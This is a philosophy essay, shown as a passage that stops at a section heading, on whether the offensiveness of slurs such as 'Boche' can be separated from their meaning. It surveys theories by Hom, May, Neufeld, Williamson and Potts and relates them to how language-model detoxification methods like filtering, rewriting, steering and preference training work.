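# Can offensiveness be separated from meaning? Slurs, thick concepts and the limits of detoxifying language models

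## What it would mean to separate offence from meaning

"Lessing was German" and "Lessing was Boche" both appear to give the nationality of Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, the eighteenth-century playwright. "Boche" is a dated term of abuse for Germans, familiar from the two world wars, and a speaker who uses it shows contempt for them. Philosophers of language ask what the second sentence adds to the first. The question now matters in practice because developers of language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it) try to rid their models of abusive language while keeping everything else the models can express. Whether they can do so depends partly on whether the contempt in a word like "Boche" can be separated from the rest of its meaning.

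Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, find little philosophical work on the subject from before this century. They suggest the reason is that nearly everyone assumed abusive words offend because of what they mean. Theorists have since proposed almost every kind of meaning as the source of the offence, and a minority deny that meaning is the source at all.

A slur is a word that by convention disparages people for belonging to a group. Its neutral counterpart is a word that supposedly picks out the same group without disparaging it, as "German" does for "Boche". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* includes this contrast in its working definition of a slur, but also reports Lauren Ashwell's argument that some gendered slurs have no neutral counterpart. She objects partly to theories on which a slur and its counterpart contribute the same thing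 to a sentence, because they allow that someone could "sanitize" the slur, removing the derogation without changing the semantic meaning. If a slur has no counterpart, it is hard to see what the sanitized word would mean.

Four kinds of content recur in these debates. Truth-conditional content is the part of a sentence's meaning that determines whether it is true. "Lessing was German" is true if he was German and false otherwise. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "John stopped smoking" presupposes that he used to smoke. On a stricter definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) traces to P. F. Strawson, one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. A conventional implicature is something a word commits the speaker to by convention without affecting whether the sentence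 is true. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* adapts from H. P. Grice, "The queen is English and therefore brave", the word "therefore" commits the speaker to the idea that bravery follows from being English. Expressive content shows an attitude without describing it, as "That damn dog is barking again" shows irritation. Milder cases are common, such as the contrast between "horse" and "nag" or "father" and "dad" in LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning Ouch and oops*.

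### Derogation and offence

Derogation is the act of disparaging someone, while offence is the upset or outrage that words cause in hearers. They usually occur together, and much of the literature treats them as one, but either can occur without the other. A slur in a speech at a racist rally derogates its targets even if none of them is there to take offence, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out. *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs* (Liu, 2021) gives a clearer example. A police officer lost his job for calling the baseball player Carl Crawford "Monday", a covert slur for Black Americans in Boston slang. People used the code so that they could derogate without outsiders noticing.

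Examples of offence without derogation are easy to find but need to be chosen carefully. Christopher Hom and Robert May give the example of a man who calls "You're beautiful" to a woman walking past. One can reply that the fault lies in how the man used the words, not in the words themselves, and that any word can offend if someone uses it badly enough. Liu answers with the name "Falklands". Many Argentinians, who call the islands the Malvinas, take offence at the name even in a sentence praising the islands, yet it disparages nobody.

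Liu explains the gap with a distinction from J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. Derogating is an illocutionary act, something a speaker does in speaking, like promising. Offending is a perlocutionary act, an effect on the audience, like frightening people with a ghost story. Gray, in *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances*, separates affective offence, the emotional and bodily jolt that taboo words cause, from moral offence, which a hearer can reasonably take at wrongful conduct. Someone who has just learned that an unfamiliar word is a slur may have grounds for moral offence without feeling any affective offence. Renée Bolinger, whose division the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes whether hearers in fact take offence, whether the utterance warrants offence, and whether it is rational for hearers to take offence,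 which it can be even if the utterance doesn't warrant it. If a foreigner uses a slur without knowing what it is, the target's offence is rational but perhaps unwarranted. So a claim to have made some text "less offensive" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these decreased and whether derogation decreased too.

### Four tests

Arguments about slurs rely heavily on four tests, each of which puts the word in a different context to see what survives. "Boche" is a convenient example because it has lost so much of its force, but that also makes it a poor gauge of offence. Stojnić and Lepore use fictional slurs and ask readers to check their reactions against real words they know.

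One test is to embed a slur and its neutral counterpart under "not" or "if". A speaker who says "Lessing was not German" doesn't call anyone German. A speaker who says "Lessing was not Boche" also denies that Lessing was German, but still expresses contempt for Germans. "If Lessing was Boche, he probably read Luther" leaves his nationality open but still conveys the contempt. Linguists call this projection, and it is characteristic of presuppositions. For example, "John didn't stop smoking" still suggests that he once smoked. It helps to test more than one embedding, because an inference can survive in one and disappear in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, while "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

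The "if" test also distinguishes slurs from ordinary presuppositions. "If John used to smoke, then he stopped smoking" does not presuppose that John smoked, because the first half supplies that assumption as a hypothesis. Stojnić and Lepore construct a parallel sentence with "mudblood", a slur in the Harry Potter novels for wizards with non-wizard parents (the neutral term is "muggle-born"). With "Boche" and "German", the sentence becomes "If Germans are inferior for being German, then Lessing was Boche". They judge that such a sentence still offends, even though the derogatory assumption is only hypothetical. Ordinary insults behave differently, since someone who says "Steve is not a bastard" disparages neither Steve nor anyone else.

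In *denial*, the speaker uses the word and then disowns the attitude, as in "Lessing was Boche, but there is nothing wrong with being German." By comparison, "John stopped smoking, but he never used to smoke" is incoherent. Stojnić and Lepore hold that the slur sentence is coherent, and that a speaker can use a slur and coherently deny any attitude or description one might read into it. Hom (2025) disagrees in *Inflammatory Content*, holding that a person who professes nothing but respect for a group while calling its members by a slur shows that they do not know how to use the word.

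Intuitions on this point seem too unsteady to rely on heavily, but the disclaimer does not make the sentence harmless. That already sets slurs apart from conversational implicatures, the suggestions that hearers draw from context. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but the speaker can cancel this suggestion completely by adding "indeed, all do".

Quoting a word is a way of mentioning it, or talking about the word itself, rather than using it to talk about the world. "'German' has six letters" and "'Boche' has five letters" both mention words, and neither is about Germans. Quotation normally removes every kind of meaning a word has in use, so someone who explains what "ouch" means isn't expressing pain. Yet Stojnić and Lepore maintain that "'mudblood' has eight letters" still offends, and they point to newspapers and scholars who mask slurs even when only discussing them. Liu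 accepts that quoted slurs offend but denies that they derogate, which is probably the right way to describe most cases. Gray adds that when a speaker repeats a bigot's words exactly, hearers can take moral offence at the bigot's original use, so even in quotation the reaction need not be a mere reflex to a forbidden sound.

Slurs are hard to paraphrase. "German" can be replaced with "a person from Germany", but "Boche" is harder. Michael Dummett, who made the word a stock example, proposed that a speaker applies it on the ground that someone is German and concludes that he is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. But a reader may feel that a calm statement about barbarity is not yet an insult. Christopher Potts found that speakers are never fully satisfied with descriptive paraphrases of expressive words, and Mildenberger's *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*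 starts from this observation. Dictionaries have the same difficulty. Stojnić and Lepore observe that the Oxford English Dictionary defines nearly every slur by one formula, the name of a group plus a label such as "derogatory", although slurs for a single group can differ greatly in severity.

However, difficulty paraphrasing a word is by itself only weak evidence that the word expresses a feeling. *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) points out that competent speakers also struggle to paraphrase "the", "but" and "however", and nobody thinks that "the" expresses a feeling.

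### Three senses of "separable"

The claim that a slur's offence is separable from its meaning could mean any of three things. The weakest is that some neutral word has the same truth conditions as the slur. The second is that one can state the offensive part on its own, as a claim or at least as a description of an attitude. The strongest is that some operation can remove the offensive part and leave the rest unchanged.

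The weakest claim is that the same thing can be said without the offence, which is close to what Grice meant by calling an implicature detachable. Even this is contentious. Popa-Wyatt (2020), in *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech*, lists Robin Jeshion and Elisabeth Camp among those who hold that slurs and their counterparts have the same truth conditions, while Hom and May hold that the slurring sentence is always false, because nobody deserves contempt for belonging to a group. Grice's own example may not be detachable either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* reports the objection that a speaker who says the queen is English *and therefore* brave must mean that her bravery follows from her being English, but a speaker who says she is English *and* brave need not. On that view, the implication is not detachable from what the speaker says.

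Even if "German" and "Boche" have the same truth conditions, it does not follow that anyone can state what "Boche" adds. Consider Gottlob Frege's pair "dog" and "cur". If the two words apply to exactly the same animals, a learner who knows the word "dog" can tell which animals count as curs, but not how to put into words what "cur" adds. "Flea-ridden" does not capture it, since a speaker can call a freshly washed spaniel a cur. The paraphrase test concerns what the two words do not share, so matching truth conditions do not settle it.

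It also doesn't follow that we can remove the offence from a sentence and leave the rest intact. Replacing "Boche" with "German" works well enough in "Lessing was Boche", but it makes "'Boche' has five letters" false. It also turns "The sergeant called Lessing a Boche" from a report of abuse into a report of something innocuous, so readers no longer learn what the sergeant did. The offensive word must also be found before it can be replaced. "Monday" in the Boston code has a neutral counterpart, but a procedure that uses only the text cannot substitute it until it can distinguish the coded word from the day of the week. And "the rest" may include more than truth conditions. "Lessing was Boche" gives hearers evidence that the speaker despises Germans, and "Lessing was German" does not.

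Even someone who can state the offensive part of a word may not be able to remove it. Dummett stated it for "Boche", but held that the ground for applying the word and the conclusion drawn from it both belong to its meaning, so that "neither could be severed without altering its meaning".

### Where interventions act on a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Many layers then revise each vector based on the tokens before it, so "Monday" in a note about a meeting can end up with a different vector from "Monday" in a racist joke. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers come from training, which adjusts billions of internal weights until the model predicts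 text well. This procedure does not reserve some numbers for the group a word refers to and others for the attitude it conveys, though such a division might emerge.

A value-shaping intervention is any change to a model's data, training, internal states or output that aims to alter the values it shows. Detoxification refers to the methods that specifically reduce toxic language.

Filtering keeps or discards whole texts without changing them. A developer removes documents from the training data, or blocks a model's answers, if they contain a listed word or if a classifier gives them too high a toxicity score. This score is an estimate of how likely people are to find the text rude, abusive or hateful.

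Rewriting has to make an offensive text milder while preserving its content. The crudest versions replace words on a list, while others use a model trained on pairs of offensive and neutral sentences. Rewriting is the method closest to turning "Lessing was Boche" into "Lessing was German".

Steering changes a model's vectors while it runs, without changing its weights. Developers commonly average the vectors over texts that show a trait, subtract the average over texts that do not, and treat the difference *v* as the direction for that trait. At some layer they then replace each vector *h* with *h* + α*v*, where a negative α pushes the output away from the trait. If another feature has direction *u*, its strength, measured as *h*·*u*, shifts by α(*v*·*u*), which is zero only when the two directions are at right angles. When directions overlap in this way, they are entangled, and steering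 away from contempt for Germans also changes whatever else the model represents along the overlapping directions, possibly including the fact that the people are German.

Preference training changes the model's weights to make it more likely to give the kind of answer that judges prefer. The judges, who may be people or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt. In one common version, the developer fits a separate reward model that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Judges normally see only the answers, so two models that give the same polite reply get the same score, whatever associations each has between the group and the contempt.

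## Slurs as part of what is said

Perhaps "Boche" makes a further, false claim about the person. On this view, the contempt is part of the sentence's truth-conditional content, so "Lessing was Boche" misdescribes Lessing, as "Lessing was Norwegian" would, though the slur is far more unpleasant. Most theorists think instead that a slur and its neutral counterpart describe the same people and that the contempt comes from somewhere else. Christopher Hom and Robert May, the main opponents of this position, call it the identity thesis.

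### Hom's schema

Hom set out the most detailed version of the truth-conditional view in 2008, under the name "combinatorial externalism". He gave a general schema, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Slightly simplified, to apply a slur to a person *x* is to say:

*x* ought to undergo treatments *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for having traits *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, all because *x* is an *N*.

Here *N* is the neutral counterpart. With the traits Dummett gave for "Boche" and some wartime treatments added for illustration, the schema becomes "*x* ought to be interned, sacked and shunned for being barbarous and cruel, all because *x* is German". The claim requires both links, from nationality to traits and from traits to treatment. Someone who thinks that Lessing was German and happened to be a brute has not claimed this, because they don't attribute his brutality to his nationality.

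Hom holds that a social institution, such as racism or wartime xenophobia, determines what is on the two lists. The institution consists of an ideology, which supplies the traits, and a set of discriminatory practices, which supply the treatments. Speakers need not know what is on either list. Hom borrows this idea from Hilary Putnam, who observed that he could use "elm" competently without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because the word's meaning depends on other people and on the trees themselves.

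This theory explains why a speaker who says "I adore the Boche, they are my favourite people" still disparages Germans, since private affection does not change what the word means. It also explains why slurs for different groups differ in severity, because the institutions behind them differ. The theory also allows for a slur to weaken as hostility to its targets fades, as "Boche" has.

Hom concedes that extending this kind of theory from words like "water" to slurs takes a substantial argument. Chemists can examine a sample of water and correct what everyone believes about it. It is much less clear how to establish whether exclusion from clubs is part of the meaning of "Boche" or just something that happened to Germans. Robin Jeshion has a different worry, that slurs often help to build the institutions that supposedly give them their meaning. *An Essentialist Theory of the Meaning of Slurs*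 (Neufeld 2019) includes a case that suggests a partial answer. On New Year's Eve 2016, the Cologne police tweeted that they were screening hundreds of people at the main station, and caused immediate outrage by referring to them with an abbreviation for "North Africans" that the public had not seen before. The public already associated North Africans with crime, so a new slur can apparently draw on an older prejudice.

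### Why nobody is a Boche

In 2013 Hom and May simplified the schema. They proposed that a slur contains a silent element, PEJ, which combines with a neutral term. PEJ(German) means roughly "ought to be judged morally bad because of being German". They then added a moral premise, and together the two have a surprising consequence:

1. A person is Boche if and only if that person ought to be judged morally bad because of being German.
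2. Nobody ought to be judged morally bad because of being German.
3. Therefore nobody is Boche.

On this view, "Boche" is like "unicorn", a meaningful word that applies to nothing. So "Lessing was Boche" is false, "Lessing was not Boche" is true, and "There are no Boches" is true even though there are millions of Germans.

On this view there are no Boches, so "All Boches are Norwegian" is true, because standard logic counts "All *F*s are *G*" as true whenever there are no *F*s. Adam Sennet and David Copp object that sentences like this seem plainly false. But the problem lies in how logicians treat "all". As Neufeld replies, "All mermaids live in Ohio" is true for the same reason, and nobody takes that as evidence that there are mermaids.

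Marques, in *Pejoratives & Oughts*, raises a more serious difficulty about the word "ought". On the standard account in linguistics, an "ought" sentence relies on a ranking of possible situations from better to worse, and it is true if what it calls for happens in all the best ones. "You ought to leave your shoes at the entrance" is true in Japan because Japanese etiquette supplies the ranking. If a xenophobic institution determines what "Boche" means, then presumably it supplies the ranking too. By that ranking, it is true that Germans ought to be shunned, so "Boche" applies to every German after all.

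Marques illustrates this with "Gothic", which Renaissance Italians used as a term of contempt for northern European art. By their standards, the Röttgen Pietà, a medieval German sculpture, ought to be despised for its northern origins, and art historians can truthfully report this. If those standards fixed the meaning of "Gothic", then some works were Gothic in the contemptuous sense. Marques concludes that Hom cannot hold both that institutions determine the meaning of slurs and that slurs apply to nobody.

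Hom could reply that the institution supplies only the lists of traits and treatments, while "ought" refers to what morality really requires. Marques considers this ad hoc, but it seems more natural than she allows, because a bigot who says that Germans ought to be shunned is making a false claim about what morality requires, not a claim about the standards of people like him. Still, the reply makes the argument depend on a moral fact that no institution determines, as Hom and May openly accept in their 2013 version.

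### Two other ways to deny that slurring sentences are true

Neufeld reaches the same conclusion, that slurs apply to nobody, without using "ought". On this theory, slurs resemble words for natural kinds. "Water" picks out whatever hidden constitution explains why samples of water are clear, drinkable and so on. A slur purports to pick out a hidden nature, or "essence", shared by a group. It is true of a person if and only if that person has the essence and the essence causes the bad traits that people stereotypically ascribe to the group. For "Boche", this would be an inner Germanness that makes people barbarous and cruel. No such essence exists, so the word applies to nobody, just as "phlogiston" applies to nothing because the substance that early chemists thought burning things released does not exist.

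Neufeld uses the theory to explain why slurs are dehumanizing. Young children expect a kangaroo raised among goats to be good at hopping, because they think hopping is in its nature. Neufeld argues that a slur likewise represents people as bound by nature to behave badly, whatever their circumstances or choices. One might object that oppression can give a group some of the traits in the stereotype, for example by keeping its members poor. Neufeld answers that an essence has to be internal to the person, and poverty that results from discrimination is not.

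Hom thinks the bigot is wrong about what people deserve, while Neufeld thinks he is wrong about what causes their behaviour. Hom's schema contains the neutral counterpart, "German", so anyone who is Boche must be German. Neufeld's does not, so a bigot can say of a brutal Dutchman "He isn't German, but deep down he's a Boche" without contradicting himself. Many philosophers regard such uses as figurative, but Neufeld thinks they are literal and compares them to "I know you haven't lied, but deep down, you're a liar."

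In his 2008 book *When Truth Gives Out*, Mark Richard defends a position between these theories and the identity thesis. He holds that slurring sentences are neither true nor false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that "Lessing was Boche" correctly classifies Lessing as German. But the sentence also represents Lessing as despicable for being German, and Richard thinks we cannot call the classification true without endorsing that representation. He also argues that to call a sentence false is to say that a well-placed "not" would correct it, and "My neighbour isn't Boche, she's Danish" does not correct the contempt.

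The encyclopedia's main objection is that Richard never explains how a slur represents its target. It also suggests that "fascist" is a slur for supporters of a political system, yet calling Mussolini a fascist doesn't seem to misrepresent him.

### The case for a false claim

The best evidence for the truth-conditional view is that people deny that slurs apply to them and seem to be right. In Hom's main example, from a 1963 interview, the writer James Baldwin said that he was a man and that a slur for Black Americans did not apply to him. If the slur and "Black American" have the same truth conditions, his denial was false. Hom finds it absurd to suppose that Baldwin was confused about either his race or the word.

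Defenders of the identity thesis usually reply that Baldwin was using "not" to object to a word, a common use that linguists call metalinguistic negation. Someone who says "I'm not cold, I'm freezing" is cold, but rejects the word "cold" as too weak. However, Baldwin went on to say that if white people think he is what the slur calls him, it means that they need him to be. That sentence has no "not" in it, and it is hard to read as a remark about vocabulary, because Baldwin thought white Americans needed a person to look down on.

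Another argument relies on replacing a slur with its neutral counterpart and checking whether the truth of the sentence changes. "Institutions that treat Germans as Boches are depraved" seems true, but "Institutions that treat Germans as Germans are depraved" does not. If the two words contributed the same thing to truth conditions, one would expect the sentences to be both true or both false. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a speaker's words can reflect someone else's point of view when they follow phrases like "treat as" and "believe that". In *What's wrong with truth-conditional accounts of slurs*, Cepollaro and Thommen (2019) suspect that this happens here.

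Hom also points out that, on the identity thesis, "All Germans are Boches" is as necessarily true as "All Germans are German", so the bigot would know a truth that decent people deny. An identity theorist can reply that some true sentences are vile to utter because of what else they convey. Theorists who place contempt in a second layer of meaning usually give this reply, and it is reasonable. It helps less with Baldwin, who seems to have said something both true and admirable. Baldwin is also a problem for Richard's view. If "Lessing was Boche" is neither true nor false, it is unclear how "Lessing was not Boche" could be true.

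### What survives "not" and "if"

The main objection to the truth-conditional view is that a slur still expresses contempt when it is embedded under "not" or "if". Cepollaro and Thommen make this objection by comparing a slur with its supposed synonym. On Hom and May's account, "Lessing was Boche" means that Lessing ought to be judged morally bad because of being German, and both sentences are offensive. But "Lessing was not Boche" is still contemptuous of Germans, whereas "It is not the case that Lessing ought to be judged morally bad because of being German" is inoffensive. If the slur and the paraphrase had the same meaning, negating them should have the same effect.

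Conditionals raise a similar problem. If nobody is Boche, the first half of "If the new clerk is Boche, he will steal from us" is false, which in elementary logic makes the whole sentence true. Richard objects that unprejudiced people should then be able to endorse it, and they would not. Slurs also express contempt when used in suppositions. Someone who says "Suppose the next applicant is Boche" disparages Germans without making a claim about anyone.

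Hom and May point to sentences in which the contempt seems to disappear, such as "There are no Boches, only Germans." Cepollaro and Thommen argue that these are cases of metalinguistic negation, and they test this by changing the form of the negation in three ways. "Yao Ming is not married, he is joined in holy matrimony" makes sense as a joke about the word "married", but the joke fails with "Yao Ming is non-married", "It's false that Yao Ming is married" or "He is joined in holy matrimony without being married". They find the same pattern with slurs. "Lessing was not Boche, he was German" works as an objection to the word, but "It's false that Lessing was Boche, he was German" and "Lessing was German without being Boche" sound wrong to them.

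These tests depend on judgements about what sounds odd, some of which are firmer than others. "It's false that Lessing was Boche, because nobody deserves contempt for being German" sounds acceptable, or at least no worse than the version with "not". So the tests weaken Hom and May's evidence but do not eliminate it, and they do not affect Baldwin's conditional.

### Offence without derogation?

Hom and May's second reply is that an embedded slur offends but doesn't derogate. They define derogation as ascribing the slur's negative property to someone, and a speaker who says "Lessing was not Boche" doesn't ascribe it to anyone. They attribute the offence to what the speaker suggests, since people generally use words they think apply to something. If John asks Mary whether she ever speaks to angels, she will infer that he believes in angels. Similarly, if he asks whether she ever speaks to Boches,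 she will infer that he thinks some people deserve contempt for being German.

Cepollaro and Thommen test this explanation with "fangs", a slur for vampires in the television series *True Blood*. Suppose Mary reassures a nervous friend by saying "There are no fangs! They don't exist." She isn't suggesting that fangs exist, but she still sounds contemptuous of vampires. So a suggestion that the word applies to something cannot be the whole source of the contempt. The example is also a problem for Neufeld, who explains projection by saying that slurs presuppose the existence of people they apply to. On that account, "She might be a mudblood" presupposes that there are mudbloods. Neufeld accepts that the presupposition probably disappears when a speaker denies that any such people exist, but Mary's sentence is still contemptuous.

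If the insult in a slur is an ordinary conversational suggestion, it should also be easy to cancel. But Jeshion observes that speakers who use a slur and then disclaim any insult are still to blame for it.

Hom has more recently argued that a speaker who uses a predicate, even under "not" or "if", makes hearers sort the world by it. A slur therefore makes hearers think for a moment as a bigot does, and the speaker also suggests that this way of sorting people is appropriate. This explanation handles "fangs" much better. But the decent paraphrase, "It is not the case that Lessing ought to be judged morally bad because of being German", also makes hearers consider the bigot's idea, and nobody finds it contemptuous. If the slur and the paraphrase have the same content, something other than content must explain why only the slur is contemptuous.

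Hom also accuses his critics of a "framework fallacy". He thinks a theory of meaning has to explain derogation, while psychology and sociology can help explain why people are upset. He is right that a theory of meaning need not explain every bad reaction to a word, such as people flinching at innocent words that sound like slurs. Stojnić and Lepore raise this case, among others, against all theories based on content.

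But disparagement, as well as upset, can survive embedding. At a rally where every listener shares his hatred of Germans, a speaker might say "If any Boches move into this street, we will know what to do." Nobody present is upset, and he has not ascribed the property to any particular person, yet he has disparaged Germans. Hom can say that the speaker only implied his contempt, but then an implication explains what the theory was supposed to explain by truth conditions. The reply succeeds only if "derogation" means ascribing a property to an individual, but what needed explaining was how slurs disparage people.

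### What replacing a slur changes

If the truth-conditional view is right, offence and meaning are inseparable in the weakest of the three senses, because a slur and its neutral counterpart are not synonyms. Replacing "Boche" with "German" turns the false sentence "Lessing was Boche" into a true one. Worse, it turns "There are no Boches", which an opponent of prejudice might say sincerely, into the absurd claim that there are no Germans. A program that rewrites offensive text by swapping words would therefore sometimes reverse the point of a sentence that condemns bigotry.

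Stating the offensive part on its own looks more promising. On Hom's theory it is an ordinary claim about what the targeted people deserve, and on Neufeld's it is a claim about what causes their behaviour. Someone who knew enough about the relevant prejudice could write the claim down and refute it, even if most people who use the slur could not. This is an attraction of the view, though the contrast between "Lessing was not Boche" and its decent paraphrase suggests that the written-out claim would not capture all of the contempt.

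Hom's and Neufeld's accounts differ on whether an editor can remove the offensive part of a slur and keep the rest. Hom's schema contains "German", so an editor can delete everything else and still say that Lessing was German, though this is a weaker claim than the original. Neufeld's schema has no such part to keep. If a bigot calls a Dutchman a Boche, changing the word to "German" introduces a mistake about the man's nationality that the bigot didn't make. Foster also denies that there is any exact relation between slurs and their supposed counterparts, and compares them to "chick flick" and "romantic comedy". Many films fit both labels, but replacing one with the other throughout a review would sometimes change which films it is about.

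## Offence as a second layer of meaning

Most philosophers who write about slurs accept that "Lessing was Boche" is true, because Lessing was German, and then have to explain what "Boche" adds to "German". A popular answer is that the word classifies Lessing as German and separately conveys contempt for Germans. Words like "not" and "if" act only on the classification, which explains why the contempt remains when a sentence is negated or made conditional. Philosophers who accept this answer disagree about whether the contempt takes the form of a claim, an assumption, a feeling or a way of thinking.

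### Frege's colouring and Dummett's rules

Gottlob Frege distinguished between what a word refers to, the sense by which it picks that thing out, and its "colouring", which is the feelings and images that go with it. Hedger's *Meaning and Racial Slurs* quotes a passage in which Frege holds that changing "horse" to "steed" alters the mood but not the thought expressed. "Dog" and "cur" differ in the same way.

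Frege also believed that colouring is not objective and that each hearer or reader has to evoke it. Michael Dummett objected that meaning can't be private in this way, because it is what speakers convey to listeners. If the contempt in "Boche" were only a private association, the word would be harmless whenever nobody present had that association. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, in Frege's defence, that a word's colouring could be its tendency to produce certain thoughts in competent hearers, just as yellow things tend to look yellow to people with normal sight in good light. But this doesn't explain how hearing a word produces those thoughts.

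Dummett's own account of "Boche" relied on inference instead of feeling. Timothy Williamson later wrote it out as two rules:

1. *x* is German. Therefore *x* is Boche.
2. *x* is Boche. Therefore *x* is cruel.

Anyone who follows both rules can judge a man's character from his nationality alone. Robert Brandom concluded that people who reject this inference can only refuse to use the word.

Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, replied that this analysis confuses different kinds of rule. A historian of the First World War understands "Boche" but has no inclination to infer that Germans are cruel, so following the rules can't be necessary for understanding the word. The first rule isn't necessary either, since a child might grow up among people who say only "Boche" and never learn the word "German". Williamson added in 2009 that anyone who understands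 the word presumably has the concept too, so following the rules isn't necessary for having the concept either. Recanati disputes this last step, arguing that someone can understand a word without having the concept that goes with it. Daniel Whiting's *Conservatives and racists* (2008) examines other replies, by Paul Boghossian and Brandom.

An inferentialist could say that the historian only needs to know which inferences the word's users make. That seems right, but then the rules describe other people's prejudices, and we still need to know why a speaker who uses the word takes them on.

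Williamson prefers to return to Frege and treat colouring as a matter of convention. On his view, "Boche" and "German" have the same truth conditions, but a speaker who uses "Boche" conventionally implicates that Germans are cruel. He compares this to "Helen is polite but honest", which has the same truth conditions as "Helen is polite and honest" but implies a contrast between the two qualities. The speaker cannot cancel the implication because it comes from the word, not from the speaker's intentions. Williamson writes that someone who calls Lessing Boche and then denies wanting to imply that Germans are cruel "merely adds hypocrisy to xenophobia".

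### Evidence for two layers

Camp (2014), in *The Semantics of Slurs*, uses bets to isolate the descriptive layer. Suppose a bigot offers to bet that a firm will hire a Boche before Christmas. A decent person should refuse a bet in those words, but if she did accept it, everyone would know that it is settled by whether the firm hires a German, not by whether Germans deserve contempt. On Hom and May's theory, by contrast, there are no Boches to hire, so the bigot would lose even if the firm hired ten Germans. In another of Camp's examples, a building is on fire and a bigot shouts that there are twenty-six people inside, using a slur for them. The fire brigade now knows how many people from that group to look for.

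Hedger takes the opposite position to Hom and May, holding that slurs express contempt but don't describe anyone. Croom (2014), in *Remarks on "The Semantics of Racial Slurs"*, replies that "He's a jerk, but I'm not saying anything about his nationality" makes sense, while "He's a Boche, but I'm not saying anything about his nationality" does not. If slurs had no descriptive content, it would also be hard to explain what makes one word a slur for Germans and another a slur for the English.

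Grammar provides some evidence for a separate expressive layer. Potts (2013), in *Expressives and the limits of compositionality*, points to the pattern "Water or no water, I'm not hiking in this heat". The speaker has to repeat the same phrase, so "Water or no cold water" is wrong. But "Wound or no bloody wound, you have to wait to see a doctor" is fine, as though "bloody" did not count as part of the phrase. Short replies follow the same pattern. If A says "I saw a shaggy dog in the park" and B answers "I did too", B's dog must also have been shaggy. But if A says "I saw your damn dog in the park", B can answer "No, you didn't, the poor thing died last week" without sharing A's irritation.

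Potts makes no claims about slurs in that work, and "Boche" differs from "damn" in an important way. An editor can delete "damn" and still have a sentence, but "Boche" is the only word in "Lessing was Boche" that gives his nationality, so an editor who deletes it has to supply another.

### Potts's expressive index

Christopher Potts developed the best-known formal theory of expressive words in 2007. Potts, in *The expressive dimension*, treats words like "damn" and "bastard" as acting directly on the context of a conversation. He gives them six properties:

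- Independence: "That damn dog is barking" is true if the dog is barking, whatever the speaker feels about the dog.
- Nondisplaceability: the word conveys something about the present conversation, even in a sentence about another time. "That bastard Kresge was late yesterday" shows what the speaker feels now.
- Perspective dependence: the feeling belongs to someone in particular, usually the speaker.
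- Descriptive ineffability: the word resists paraphrase in descriptive terms.
- Immediacy: saying the word is enough to produce its effect, as saying "I promise" is enough to make a promise.
- Repeatability: "Damn, I left my damn keys in the damn car" is angrier than the version with one "damn", and not redundant.

The theory represents feelings with "expressive indices". Zimmermann's *I like that damn paper* restates the definition of an index as a triple ⟨*a* *I* *b*⟩, where *a* is the person who has the feeling, *b* is its target, and *I* is an interval of numbers between −1 and 1. An interval below zero represents a negative feeling towards *b*, and one above zero represents a positive feeling. A narrower interval stands for a more intense and definite feeling, while the full interval [−1, 1] conveys nothing. When a speaker uses an expressive word, the context gains a new index. If it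 already had one for the same pair, the new interval replaces the old one and must lie inside it.

Suppose Anna has a dog called Rex, and nobody knows how she feels about him, so the context contains the index ⟨Anna [−1, 1] Rex⟩. Potts gives "damn" the interval [−0.7, −0.3]. Anna says "The damn dog is on the sofa". In the descriptive dimension, her sentence is true if Rex is on the sofa and false otherwise. In the expressive dimension, the index becomes ⟨Anna [−0.7, −0.3] Rex⟩, and the width of the interval falls from 2 to 0.4. If Rex is in the garden, Anna has said something false, but the index still changes. If she says "damn" again, the interval might shrink to [−0.7, −0.5].

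The theory can be extended to slurs by letting the target be a group. Suppose that "Boche" has the interval [−0.9, −0.6], a figure chosen only for illustration, and that Carl's feelings about Germans are unknown until he speaks:

| What Carl says | When it is true | Carl's interval towards Germans afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Lessing was German" | Lessing was German | [−1, 1] |
| "Lessing was Boche" | Lessing was German | [−0.9, −0.6] |
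| "Lessing was not Boche" | Lessing was not German | [−0.9, −0.6] |

"Not" reverses the truth conditions and has no effect on the interval, which is the pattern that caused Hom and May so much trouble.

The extension changes Potts's definition, which requires *b* to be an individual. Zimmermann, on other grounds, also proposes that the target can be a property. Someone can say "Peter is a damn Republican, but I still like him as a person", and the bad feeling is evidently about being a Republican, not about Peter. Allowing properties as targets also helps with a complaint in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that indices are too crude for slurs, since Bill could lower his index towards George just by saying "Here comes George!" in a contemptuous voice. A slur disparages George as a member of a group, and an index whose target is the group's defining property records that difference.

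Other problems are harder to fix. Potts gives a stronger swear word the interval [−1, −0.8], which lies outside [−0.7, −0.3], so under the rule Anna cannot move from "damn" to the stronger word. Giving "damn" a wider interval, such as [−1, −0.2], would solve this. But Anna may also forgive the dog, and narrowing cannot turn a negative interval into a positive one. A single scale also leaves out much of what a speaker feels. Potts notes that "Sam bought that damn bike" can express frustration that Sam wasted $6,000, delight that the speaker will get to try the bike, or solidarity with someone else who keeps losing races to Sam. Contempt, fear and disgust could all occupy the same interval, though they are very different attitudes towards a group of people.

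### Contempt as a side comment

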